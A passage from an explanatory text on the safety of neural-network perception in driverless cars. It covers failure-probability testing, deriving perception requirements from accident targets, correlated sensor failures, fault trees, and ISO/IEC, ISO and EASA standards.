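which is 10,000 times the estimate. Ordinary testing can remove most of this doubt. If the true figure were $10^{-4}$, the chance of seeing no failure in 100,000 independent images from actual use would be about 0.00005. After such a test, the expected failure probability falls to $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$. The same test does almost nothing against a 1% chance that the true figure is $10^{-7}$, and in that case the expected probability stays at about $10^{-9}$.

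### From a failed image to harm

Zhao describes safety as a property of a whole system and considers it misleading to assess a network's safety in isolation. Backup systems, fail-safe behaviour and human supervision all affect whether a wrong answer causes harm.

Popov and colleagues model this link for a driverless car. At any moment the car is at an intersection or between intersections, driving fast or slowly, and either braking for a hazard or not, which gives eight states. Speeds above 15 metres per second count as fast, because a collision at those speeds is likely to cause serious injuries. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard can lead to an accident or disappear when the car in front speeds up again. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between the eight states. With their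 settings for fast driving between intersections, it takes 0.8 seconds on average before a car that has overlooked a hazard either crashes or notices it.

The same reasoning converts an accident target into a requirement for perception. Suppose a car has to brake for a hazard 100 times an hour, and one overlooked hazard in 1,000 ends in an accident. To stay below $10^{-5}$ accidents per hour from this cause, the car must overlook fewer than one hazard in 10,000. If it follows other cars more closely, so that one overlooked hazard in 10 ends in an accident, the limit falls to one in a million. A classifier that only just meets the first limit would overlook hazards about 100 times too often to meet the second. Recordings of human drivers may be a poor guide to how often a driverless car has to brake, since the driverless car may keep a different following distance.

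A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a radar misses one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million. But suppose all these failures happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of obstacles. In rain, the camera misses 1% and the radar 10%, so both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 overall, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

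Dong and colleagues derive the requirements for each component from the target for the whole system. They first use a hazard and operability study, which systematically lists how each function could deviate from its purpose. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, to calculate how often each component is allowed to fail.

### Standards and regulators

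ISO/IEC's series on the robustness of neural networks covers both kinds of evidence. The 2021 overview notes that testers combine methods in practice because each addresses a different aspect of robustness. The 2023 standard on formal methods says that statistics can demonstrate robustness, but that "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". Meeting its stability criterion provides worst-case evidence, because the criterion has to hold throughout a specified range of inputs, not just on a set of test images.

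The draft on statistical methods includes a test based on failure probability. The developer sets a "critical probability" in advance, and the network counts as robust if its estimated failure probability is lower. The draft refers to Webb and colleagues' splitting method and Tit and colleagues' last particle test. It also describes a worst-case measure, the error rate under attacks with a fixed maximum perturbation. Testers would have to examine perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations.

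One example in the draft divides the test data by type of noise, such as Gaussian and uniform, and requires each part to meet its own threshold, which comes close to taking the worst case over distributions. However, the clause on critical probability specifies neither a number nor a confidence level. As worded, an extrapolation from a thousand draws would count the same as 3 million draws without a failure. The vote on the draft has closed, but ISO/IEC still lists the text as under development, so it may change.

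For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) calls for developers to argue, for each project, that the AI system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not set detailed requirements for every product, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly to make this possible. The document has a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so a failure rate can be one part of the argument. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it recommends robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data.

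Aviation rules for AI are not yet final. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third version of its technical guidance in June 2026, with comments due by August. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) calls for robustness testing and for evidence in proportion to the safety risk, but it doesn't choose between average-case and worst-case measures. It suggests that authorities ask whether a developer's evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". A failure rate from random sampling could provide this evidence for normal conditions, but a developer would probably need a targeted search to find the edge cases.
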